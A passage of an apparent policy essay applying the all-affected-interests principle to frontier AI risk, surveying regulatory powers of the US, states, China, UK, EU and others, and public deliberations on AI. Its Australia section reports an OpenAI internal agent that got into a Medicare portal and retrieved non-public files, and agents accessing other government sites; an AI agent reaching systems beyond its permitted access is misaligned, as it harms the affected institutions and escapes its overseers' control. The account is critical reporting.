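Goodin's version of the principle of affected interests implies that Bolivians should have a vote on school lunches in Norway. Critics treat this as a refutation of the principle, and most defenders respond by narrowing it. Fung and Warren each propose a narrower version that would deny Bolivians that vote. Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, would let people influence an organisation if and only if its decisions regularly or deeply affect their important interests. Warren counts only effects on people's ability to develop their capacities and govern their lives, which include effects on food, shelter, education and security but not missing a new film because the cinema is full.

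Narrowing the principle also answers an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If four men propose to the same woman, her answer will affect all of them deeply, but nobody thinks they should vote on whom she marries. Fung's version avoids this problem because it covers organisations, not personal choices. Warren adds that a vote on her marriage would violate the self-government that democracy exists to protect. Neither reply exempts an AI company, because it is an organisation and its freedom to do business doesn't include a freedom to endanger strangers.

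Including too many people can do harm as well. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects a thousand people, with a million others also voting on it. Goodin argued that the million would do no damage, since people with nothing at stake would vote more or less at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz replies that real people vote on prejudice and on their opinions about how others should live, so the million could impose their views on the thousand. This is a good reason to keep foreigners out of an assembly on AI in Utah's schools, but not out of a deliberation on catastrophic risk, because everyone is exposed to that risk.

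Another objection is circularity, which Goodin raised against the "actually affected" version of the principle. Fung thinks this conclusion is too hasty. He imagines two neighbouring towns that make separate decisions without harming each other. If one starts building power plants that send toxins into the other, the second town's residents gain a claim to influence those decisions, and the boundary of inclusion should shift. The principle can guide a series of such adjustments as the effects change, without having to settle once and for all who belongs.

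People exposed to a catastrophic risk need a say before the harm occurs, based on their exposure alone, because there may be nobody left to include afterwards. Waiting for harm to occur works for pollution, where people can notice the harm and then demand a say.

The circle is harmless to the inclusion view here. In Lagerspetz's example, the two options affect different people, so we can't tell who should vote. A dangerous training run would expose everyone to the risk, and a ban on it would deny everyone whatever benefits the model might have brought, including cures it might have helped to find. Both options affect roughly the same group, so we can identify its members before anyone decides.

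### An institution to carry it

Goodin admitted that his global electorate was wildly impractical and suggested that we approximate it as best we can. Lagerspetz doubts that this gives us any guidance, because if all of humanity can't make a decision, the best alternative might be a much smaller group rather than the next-largest one. This objection challenges the assumption that an assembly from thirty countries must be more legitimate than one from three simply because it is closer to including the whole world. But it doesn't support the confinement view either, because it gives no reason to prefer three.

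Fung's alternative to a world government is for each person to belong to many overlapping groups, one for each organisation that seriously affects her. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, argues that such groups are already common, citing school districts, the joint commission through which Canada and the United States manage the Great Lakes, and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These arrangements bring together people or governments with a common problem and leave existing states in place. In the two international examples, though, governments do most of the representing. Those examples show that governments can cooperate across borders on a common problem, but they don't show that ordinary people have a say in that cooperation.

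Terry Macdonald, another contributor to Fung and Gray's collection, also starts from existing institutions, and reads the principle as a guide to distributing power within them, whether they are states, companies or the mixed bodies that regulate global supply chains. If a mining company damages a community and the local government sides with the company, the residents may bypass their government and take part directly in regulating the company. But Macdonald would include people only where the institution can advance their interests. When a company consults villagers about pollution it has neither the expertise nor the will to stop, the consultation is public relations.

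Applied to frontier AI, this reading supports the confinement view's claims about power. An outside public gains little from a seat in a global forum that nobody listens to, or from a developer's survey of its users. It should instead seek a hearing in Washington, Beijing or London. Macdonald concedes that starting from existing institutions may leave unjust ones as they are.

Fung reports a survey that shows why leaders' goodwill is not enough. When researchers asked the heads of international aid organisations whom they ought to answer to, they named, among others, the people their programmes were meant to help. When asked whom they actually answered to, they named mainly their donors and boards.

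Most objections about scale are objections to a global vote. Dahl worried that citizens of a very large political system have little chance to influence its decisions, and Anna Stilz, a critic of the principle in the same collection as Macdonald, adds that people voting on a global scale may lack the information and media they need to use their voice. A mini-public avoids both problems, because it is small and its members hear evidence. A random sample of a thousand people represents eight billion almost as accurately as it represents eight million. A global assembly still faces serious obstacles, because many countries have no reliable list of residents from which to draw names and some governments might punish citizens for what they say. It is therefore harder to organise than a national one, but it doesn't require a world government.

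Some critics think outsiders need protection more than a voice. Joseph Carens, writing about migration in the collection, argues that questions about what states may decide matter more than questions about who takes part. Stilz notes that a vote may not protect a minority such as the Navajo, whom the wider American electorate can outvote. On this view, the Peruvian needs a right not to be endangered, and a treaty could give her one without anyone consulting her.

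This answer depends on an agreement we don't have about what the right contains. A right to face no risk at all would forbid aircraft to fly over houses, so the right must allow some risk. Somebody has to decide what chance of catastrophe is too high and what benefits could justify a lower one, and we can't derive the number from a theory of rights. Deliberation on frontier AI risk is supposed to inform that decision, so the Peruvian again has a claim to take part as soon as anyone tries to write the treaty.

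### Why catastrophe is an easier case than trade or migration

A tariff on shoes may put a foreign worker out of work, save a domestic worker's job and raise shoe prices for everyone else. To apply the all-affected principle, we would have to decide which of these interests are important enough to count and how to compare them. Migration adds a conflict between two kinds of self-government. Would-be migrants have a lot at stake in the rules that keep them out, but Stilz argues that a group with shared values can't govern itself if outsiders who don't share them can influence its decisions.

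Catastrophic risk raises fewer of these problems. Nearly everyone stands to lose their own life and the lives of people they love, so we don't have to argue about whether the interest is important enough. The stakes are also roughly equal, and according to Angell and Huseby, Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the usual argument for equal votes works best in that case. Giving people an equal say is then nearly the same as giving them a say in proportion to their stakes, though some difference remains because a country with few hospitals would suffer more from an engineered disease than a rich one.

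Self-determination is a weaker defense for the host state here than it is for control of its borders. A people may claim the right to decide whom to admit, but it can hardly claim a right to expose everyone else to extinction. In Warren's view, states exist to secure the conditions in which individuals can govern their lives, not to let members exercise their autonomy at the expense of nonmembers. It is also fairly clear whose decisions are at issue, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. By contrast, Melissa Lane, who applies the principle to climate change in Fung and Gray's collection, has to deal with emissions that everyone has contributed to and that have accumulated over centuries.

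This argument assumes that the risk is substantial. If the chance that an AI system escapes human control is negligible, a training run affects the Peruvian about as little as Norwegian school lunches do, and she loses her claim to a say in it. Experts disagree so widely about the odds that neither side can treat this premise as settled. The principle is also less useful for the milder items on Amodei's list. Jobs lost to AI raise the same difficulties as jobs lost to trade, so outsiders' claims there are more contestable.

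### A hearing, a seat and a vote

Lagerspetz rejects the all-affected principle as a way of deciding who may vote, but he accepts a weaker version, in which people have a presumptive right to be heard by an organisation whose decisions significantly affect their lives. Depending on the case, they might be entitled to be informed and consulted, to appeal, or to demand that the organisation reconsider. He adds that American decisions may affect him more than those of his own government in Finland. This gives him no right to take part in American politics, but it may give the US government a duty to consider his interests.

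The claim to be heard is weaker than a claim to vote because it doesn't include a share of the power to decide. Officials must listen, and perhaps give reasons, but they can still refuse. This also makes the claim much easier to justify, because foreigners who only have a right to be heard can't outvote Americans on how to run America. Carol Gould, who defends the all-affected principle in Fung and Gray's collection, likewise thinks that affected outsiders should have democratic input, though not necessarily fully equal rights of participation.

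A right to be heard may also be a first step toward global democracy. Goodin's *Global democracy* compares that process with the way countries became democratic at home. The British Reform Acts, which extended the vote, came late, after limits on the sovereign's arbitrary power and arrangements that made the sovereign accountable to others. If global democracy develops in the same order, it would be too early to demand a vote for everyone now.

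A seat in a mini-public gives someone more than a hearing but less than a vote in an election, because the members vote on a recommendation that the government can reject. Lagerspetz's right to be heard doesn't clearly extend to a seat, since an organiser could satisfy it by inviting outsiders to give evidence. Including outsiders such as Peruvians as members needs a further argument, for example that people judge a risk differently when those it endangers are sitting beside them and can respond.

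Defenders of confinement can therefore concede quite a lot. An American assembly could take evidence from people in Peru and Kenya, consider what each option would mean for them, and publish its reply to their objections. Congress could require regulators to review the effects abroad before they license a large training run. Both measures are consistent with the exclusive reading, because the assembly's members would still all be Americans. The priority and addressee readings already leave room for an assembly of Peruvians. But a defender of the exclusive reading can't offer people abroad membership, which would let them help choose the witnesses and vote on the recommendation instead of only answering questions as witnesses.

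## Which states can regulate frontier developers

The confinement view depends on the factual claim that only a few governments can bind frontier developers. To bind a company, a government needs leverage over something the company can't easily give up. Host states have this leverage by definition, because the company has its headquarters there, trains its models in data centres there, or both. Many other countries have some other source of leverage, though it usually gives a government less power. They may control the supply of chips for those data centres or have customers the company wants to keep, or their courts may be able to hear cases about harm a model does there.

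### Headquarters, data centres and chips

A government has the most power over a company whose managers and staff work in its territory. Its courts can order the managers to stop a project and punish those who refuse, and its officials can enter the company's offices. A developer that tried to move abroad would have to take its models with it. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, giving a foreigner a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, probably counts as a release of technology under American export rules. The government could therefore require a licence for the move.

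Developers can train models far from their headquarters. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese developers had been renting computing power on restricted American chips in data centres outside China, and that the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026. During such a training run, the government of the country with the data centre can send inspectors or cut the power. But the developer can do its next run somewhere with looser rules.

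The supply of chips depends on companies in several countries. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use for training. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest circuits. The Taiwanese and Dutch governments both license exports and have used their licences to keep technology from Chinese buyers. In principle, either government could slow every frontier developer in the world.

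This power is much blunter than control over a headquarters. A halt in exports would not affect chips already in data centres, and it would harm hospitals and weather forecasters as well as AI companies. Taiwan or the Netherlands could threaten a halt to extract safety promises from American developers, but both rely heavily on the United States for defence, so the threat would not be very credible.

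The United States has used chip controls more freely against developers it doesn't host. Lau and colleagues say that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. They also say that leaders of both parties in the House want new chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. American officials can therefore affect how fast a company in Hangzhou trains its next model, but they can't tell it which safety tests to run. Their control over chips is also imperfect, since the department added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, to its trade blacklist only on 23 November.

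### The export order behind the Fable withdrawal

The June order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 is the most dramatic use so far of a host government's power, but its legal basis is shaky. Commerce sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) says Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere, including those living in the United States. According to Harvard Law Review, Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to everyone who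 isn't American.

The legal dispute is about what counts as an export. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who sends a prompt to Fable receives an answer, not the weights or source code, so it is hard to say what technology Anthropic has released. The Commerce Department has long classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

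The best reply for Commerce concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, access starts to resemble release. Harvard Law Review finds this reply weak because people can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. On 23 June, a company filed a lawsuit challenging the order.

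Anthropic disputed how serious the security flaw was but complied. On 26 June the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026), and four days later it dropped the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic's promises in exchange included helping with standards for future models and reporting malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic breaks its promises (Cybersecurity News, 2026). In the same weeks, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default" (NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026).

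Two of the leading developers changed their release plans within a month, without waiting for a court to rule on whether the government could compel them. A company that needs its home government's goodwill on contracts, visas and power lines has good reasons to comply with an order of doubtful legality. This gives the home government an advantage beyond its statutory powers, which supports the confinement view. But Just Security raises the concern that one-off private directives leave the public uninformed about the threat, and a citizens' assembly would struggle to advise on a power that officials exercise by confidential letter.

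The order is also weaker evidence about training than it first seems, because Commerce controlled who could use two finished models. The order did reach inside the company to some extent, since it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). But American staff remained free to use the models and to train their successors.

### American law at the end of 2026

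Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on the debate on 2 December, but individual states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. They must also send the office summaries of how they assess the risks of using their own models internally, before or without any public release. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each.

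New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has a third frontier law, SB 315. Neither state is the main home of a leading developer, but their laws bind California companies that do business in those states. This regulation through market access works because American courts will enforce it against American companies. A foreign country may find it much harder to collect a fine from OpenAI, even if it has more people than Illinois.

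The White House has tried to stop states from regulating AI. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The administration can still press legislators directly. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a frontier AI bill in Utah passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, nevertheless thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

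In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal law that would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. In an interview in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), Trahan said the federal government would regulate how companies develop frontier models, while states would keep their authority over products, deployment and use. She justified this division by saying that catastrophic risks, including loss of control, begin at the development stage. The draft would also have placed independent auditors inside the largest developers and raised a federal testing centre's annual budget from $15 million to $100 million.

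The formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July and covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its requirements would include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. It would also have barred states from adding their own obligations in those areas. Trahan changed course on 19 November and proposed that federal law set a minimum and that stricter state laws remain in force, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Lau and colleagues add that her new version would require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both chambers in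 the November elections, so a stricter bill has better prospects in 2027 than it had in the summer, although the president could veto it.

Until then, the closest thing to a national standard is a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House in September 2026. They agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce the accord.

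### Beijing, London and Brussels

Chinese companies that offer generative AI to the public have to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if their services could sway public opinion. Officials can refuse or delay a launch, which gives them more power over products than any American regulator has by statute. But the 2023 rules exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China. Beijing has other ways to stop a training run, since the Communist Party can put great pressure on any large company.

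Of the three countries that the confinement view usually names, Britain has the least power to regulate frontier developers. The government's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, but only because the companies agree to it. Parliament had passed no statute on frontier models by the autumn of 2026. Ministers can review takeovers of AI companies on national security grounds, but that power doesn't let them regulate a model that DeepMind is already training. DeepMind's American parent, Alphabet, could also move a project to California if British rules became too strict.

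The European Union has clearer statutory powers over frontier developers than Britain does, although it hosts none of the leading ones. Mistral, in Paris, trains general-purpose models, but they trail those of the American leaders. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine such a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

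| Jurisdiction | What it hosts | What it can legally compel | What it has used |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI; Nvidia | Export licences for chips and, on disputed authority, for access to models; no general frontier statute | The June 2026 order to Anthropic; chip controls against China |
| California, New York and Illinois | Most leading developers in California; offices and customers in the other two | Safety plans and incident reports, with fines; in California, also reports on internal use | California's law since January 2026; New York's takes effect in January 2027 |
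| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others | Security assessments and filing before a public launch | Routine filing since 2023 |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind; the AI Security Institute | Review of takeovers; nothing specific to frontier models | Testing by agreement with the companies |
| European Union | Mistral | Documents, evaluations, withdrawal from the market, and fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Duties on providers since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 |
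| Taiwan | TSMC | Export licences for chips | Restrictions on sales to Chinese companies |
| Netherlands | ASML | Export licences for chipmaking machines | Refusal to let the most advanced machines go to China |

The usual list of three publics is hard to defend if publics are chosen by what their governments can compel. On existing statutory powers, EU citizens have a better claim than the British, and Californians, whose state government already receives reports on the internal use of frontier models, have a better claim than other Americans. Britain could pass a law tomorrow, but if the test includes powers a government could give itself, Taiwan and the Netherlands should be on the list as well.

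### Power over products and power over training

The confinement view is strongest when applied to what happens before release. A developer trains a model, tests it, and often lets its own staff and agents use it for months before any customer does. Some models never go on sale. A foreign government's control over market access gives it no leverage until there is a product to sell, whereas the host government can intervene from the first day of training.

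The EU's AI Act illustrates this limit. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Once the model is on the market, the company must document how the model was trained, and the makers of the most powerful models must also assess risks that arise from development. The Commission can therefore review training afterwards, but it can't stop a training run in Texas that is going wrong.

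Germany can largely protect its people from a flawed medical chatbot by banning its sale, since the chatbot harms nobody until people use it. But an AI system could escape human control during training or testing, in which case banning its sale in Germany would not protect Germans. This problem grows as companies use models to build other models, so Trahan's proposed audits of that work are more relevant to catastrophic risk than most product rules.

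However, a jurisdiction with a large market can regulate earlier stages of development than the AI Act does. The US Food and Drug Administration inspects factories in India that make drugs for American patients, and can block imports from any that refuse inspection. India's government doesn't have to compel the owners to admit inspectors, because they want to sell in the US. The EU could similarly bar all of OpenAI's products unless the company opened its training runs to European inspectors. OpenAI would then have to either accept the inspections or lose its European revenue.

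Three things would make this harder with AI than with drugs. A pharmaceutical factory makes the same pill every day, so an inspection in March is evidence about the pills made in June, but each frontier training run is a new experiment. The host government might also forbid the inspection on national security grounds, and the company could not obey both governments. Finally, the threat only works for a government whose market the company would hate to lose, so the EU can make it credibly but Kenya can't.

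The claim that only host states can bind developers is too strong for products but roughly right for training. Even so, host governments have hardly used their power over training. California comes closest by requiring companies to report to the state on their internal use of models, but this gives no one there a say in whether a model gets built.

This is a good reason to address demands about training to Washington, Sacramento or Beijing. Demands about products can sensibly be addressed to Brussels as well. Whether citizens' deliberation can get any of these governments to use its powers is a separate question.

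### Australia and the Medicare breach

A 2026 data breach in Australia shows what a country without a frontier developer can do after a model causes trouble there. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved files that were not public. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was internal, so no rule about products on sale in Australia would have applied to it.

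OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at its address for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day and confirmed the problem four days after that. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

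A joint committee of the Australian parliament took up the matter on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Sam Altman declined to appear and that OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who flew in from the United States and apologised. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if the company hadn't written, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

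Kwon said OpenAI had been trying to work out a standard for its "voluntary actions", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The phrase was accurate, since OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could decide for themselves whether to notify a victim. OpenAI gave the committee an apology and answers because it wanted to repair relations with a government and a market it cared about.

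Punishment looked no more likely. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a republished news report, says that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police had opened no investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation doesn't show that the agent broke no law, since an offence can go unreported. But computer crime laws usually require someone to have intended the access, and the company says nobody there wanted its software to do what it did.

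On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government published the recommendations but not the findings behind them. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, the government plans to require AI companies to report breaches and to create a regulator that can impose significant penalties and evaluate models independently, with a bill due in 2027. Officials will also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent serious misconduct by its AI systems.

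A reporting duty would help, though less than the angry public might expect. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach, then at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. If the reporting deadline runs from discovery, as such deadlines usually do, the law would have shortened only the second period. Closer monitoring might have led OpenAI to find the breach sooner. Kwon said the company now watches its training runs in real time, which had allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. OpenAI made that change in its own training environments, which Australian inspectors have no right to enter.

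A failure-to-prevent offence would not require prosecutors to prove that anyone intended the harm. The offence could give OpenAI a reason to take more care in California, just as manufacturers take more care at home when they could be sued abroad. But Australia would have to collect the fine. It could seize OpenAI's Australian assets or bar the company from selling there until it paid. Beyond that, it would need help from American courts, which generally refuse to enforce foreign criminal fines.

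Albanese wants the planned regulator to oversee security controls during the development of AI systems as well as their deployment. It can oversee the development of a model in Melbourne, but for a model developed in San Francisco it needs either the company's consent or a condition on the company's Australian business. If meeting that condition costs more than the business is worth, the company may leave Australia. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting, which suggests that it would burden them little. They would presumably be less willing to stop training agents that can reach the internet if the Australian government asked.

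Several countries together could ask for more. Chatham House's researchers recommend that governments outside the two AI superpowers form coalitions around shared standards, including incident reports that work across borders. If the governments of every place OpenAI's agents had got into adopted the same reporting duty and threatened the same loss of business, the company could hardly withdraw from all of them. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concedes, though, that the UN process behind this idea can't impose binding constraints on the United States or China.

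For now, Australians depend on laws they have no say in. California's incident-reporting rule mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic damage, so the Medicare breach probably did not qualify. If it had, OpenAI would have had to tell California's emergency office, but the law does not require that office to tell the Australian government.

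## What national public dialogues on AI have changed

The confinement view relies on governments listening when their own citizens deliberate. The best test would be for a host government to ask a national mini-public how much frontier AI risk to accept, and to promise beforehand to respond to its recommendations. As far as the public record shows, no host government had done this by late November 2026.

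There is some indirect evidence. People in the United States, China and Britain have deliberated or commented on other questions about AI, and Britain has held public dialogues on disputed technologies for more than twenty years.

### Britain, from GM crops to AI skills

In the summer of 2003 the British government paid for GM Nation?, a public debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops commercially. An independent board ran it. Local groups held several hundred meetings, and people sent in about 37,000 feedback forms, most of them hostile to the crops. Because people with strong views were more likely to turn up, the board also recruited 77 others to discuss the subject in small groups. These recruits started out more open-minded, but their doubts grew as they learned more. In March 2004 the government refused to ban GM crops, said it would decide case by case, and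 approved one variety of maize with conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, dropped it within weeks and blamed the conditions.

Sciencewise, the government's programme for public dialogue on science and technology, began in 2004. It pays up to half the cost of a dialogue and supplies an adviser. Weeks (2026), in *Sciencewise*, explains that each dialogue must have a clear link to a policy decision, and that the organisers must know who will be listening. Most citizens' panels on AI have no such guarantee, although officials who listen to a dialogue still don't have to act on it.

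Weeks, who directs the programme, cites as one of her strongest examples a 2012 dialogue on a fertility treatment that uses genetic material from three people to prevent inherited mitochondrial disease. The fertility regulator commissioned it, and more than 1,000 members of the public took part, most of them by answering a survey, along with almost 2,000 other stakeholders. Parliament legalised the treatment in 2015, and ten years later British newspapers reported that eight babies had been born free of the disease. Weeks says legalisation caused little controversy because the dialogue had brought out people's ethical worries in time for the regulations to address them. She has an interest in saying so, and 128 MPs voted against the change. Still, the regulator used the findings to shape the rules, and no British exercise on AI has had so clear a result.

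In both cases the government was inclined to let the technology go ahead. The public mostly accepted the fertility treatment and helped officials see how to introduce it, whereas most of those who spoke up about GM crops wanted ministers to stop. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a government accepts advice on how to do something more readily than advice not to do it. An assembly on frontier AI could well recommend a halt to a government that is counting on AI for economic growth, which would put it in a position more like GM Nation? than the fertility dialogue.

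The department responsible for AI policy has also used a public dialogue, but on a much milder subject. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) reports on a dialogue in which the research company Ipsos brought 45 people together for about 13.5 hours. Ipsos asked them what skills they would need to live with AI over the next two, five and ten years, at home, in school, in hospital and elsewhere. Most expected AI products to get easier to use and didn't think they would need many new skills. They cared more about controlling when they used AI. They also asked for companies to label AI-generated content, and for clear guidelines to keep humans in charge where hospitals and schools adopt AI.

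Ipsos passed the dialogue's scenarios to employers and other stakeholders for refinement. The government published the report in January 2026, ten months after the research ended, with a notice that the findings do not represent its views or policy. Commissioned research usually carries such a notice, so it doesn't mean the government rejected the findings. But the department didn't have to say which of the participants' suggestions it would take up, and we can't trace any decision to their suggestions.

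The People's Panel on AI came closer to addressing frontier risk. Connected by Data, a non-profit that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, convened it for the AI Fringe, a series of events held alongside the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The panel's eleven members made seven recommendations. According to Connected by Data's *Involving the public in AI policymaking*, the first was a global governing body for AI. The panel also asked for training to help people through changes at work, and for a continuing national conversation that would keep the panel going.

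The British government hadn't convened the panel and didn't have to respond to it. Three years later there is no global body with authority over frontier developers, but no single government could have created it, so its absence is weak evidence that the panel had no influence on the British government. Eleven people are also too few to represent the British public. The panel is better evidence that ordinary people can work through the subject in a few days than that ministers will act on their conclusions.

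In spring 2026, 99 participants from government, the health service, finance, universities and the wider public spent a day on AI policy in Edinburgh. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that they want the UK government to set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society. It also cites a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

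Britain thus has more practice at public dialogue than any other host state, but the least power over developers. Ministers might know how to use a British assembly's report but have no statute that allows them to act on it.

### American assemblies without a government behind them

In the United States, researchers have organised the national deliberations on AI, and no federal agency has had to respond to them. In *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, Zhang (2024) describes what she calls the country's first national public assembly on AI governance. Her team drew forty adults at random from the population, who met by video over eight days and heard from eight computer scientists and ethicists. They discussed systems that use health records, images of faces, search histories and administrative data. Most wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to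 decide who is accountable when an AI system causes harm. Zhang called on federal agencies to use such assemblies when writing rules.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a larger exercise in October 2025, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. This deliberative poll had 202 participants from across the country and a separate group of 52 from Colorado. The researchers compared them with control groups of 273 Americans and 67 Coloradans who did not deliberate. The control groups matter because opinion on AI can shift in a few weeks for reasons unrelated to the discussion, such as news of a breach. If the participants' views changed and the control groups' didn't, deliberation is the most likely cause. The Colorado sample was so small, though, that sampling error alone can put a percentage off by about 14 points in either direction.

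The participants considered proposals from Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which set duties for companies that use algorithms to help decide who gets a job, a home or medical treatment. The Act did not cover generative AI or the danger of losing control of a frontier model, so the participants were not judging catastrophic risk.

Their timing was excellent, however, because Colorado's legislators had just postponed the law and the governor's working group was starting to redraft it. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement. According to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026), the new law is lighter and the 2024 act will never take effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) adds that consumers will still have certain rights when a company's automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. The replacement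 takes effect in January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it.

People who followed the redraft attribute it to other causes. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) cites fears of overregulation, the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws, the EU's decision to delay parts of its own act, and the report of a bipartisan legislative committee. *From pause to progress* (Morris Saunders and Furman, 2026) instead credits the governor's working group, which brought consumer advocates and other interested parties together for about five months. The poll may have had some small influence that neither account picked up, but its participants, unlike the working group's members, were not negotiating the text.

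Stanford also ran a forum on AI agents in November 2025, with 503 participants from the United States and India. Stanford FSI lists Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and other companies as partners. Participants from a host state and an outside state deliberated on the same questions, but their audience was the companies and included no government.

### What Americans tell pollsters and what Washington does

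US opinion polls are awkward for the confinement view. In *AI poll results* (2026), a US survey from April, 75% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI and 4% wanted less. Rose cites a finding that nearly eight in ten Americans consider it urgent for the government to regulate AI. By the end of September, the federal government had responded with the voluntary accord, under which companies would, in President Trump's words, "self-police", according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. In November, after a string of technology failures had alarmed the public, Trump said "It's life", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

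A government that answered closely to its citizens would presumably have done more. One possible explanation is that politicians who want to respond have no clear instruction to follow, because Americans, as Rose notes, agree on urgency but not on whom to trust with the job. A mini-public could help with that, because its members have time to compare the options. Another possible explanation is that people favour regulation but choose candidates based on other issues, such as prices or immigration. A mini-public can't do much about that unless its work gets enough attention to change what voters care about.

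Landemore and Tang offer a third explanation, that Washington and Beijing each fear that slowing down first would give the other an advantage, and that American companies and officials use this fear as their main argument against binding rules. If Landemore and Tang are right, better deliberation among Americans would not be enough, because the obstacle is partly in China. Defenders of confinement could answer that their proposal also covers China, but an assembly in Ohio can't reassure Congress about what Beijing will do.

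Strong and lopsided demand from the American public has so far produced little federal law. This doesn't prove that American opinion is powerless, since legislation often lags behind opinion by years and Congress could still pass a frontier law in 2027. But anyone who defends confining deliberation to developer-hosting states has to explain why a report from 150 Americans would lead to legislation when the opinion of three quarters of the public has not.

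### California's promise to use the findings

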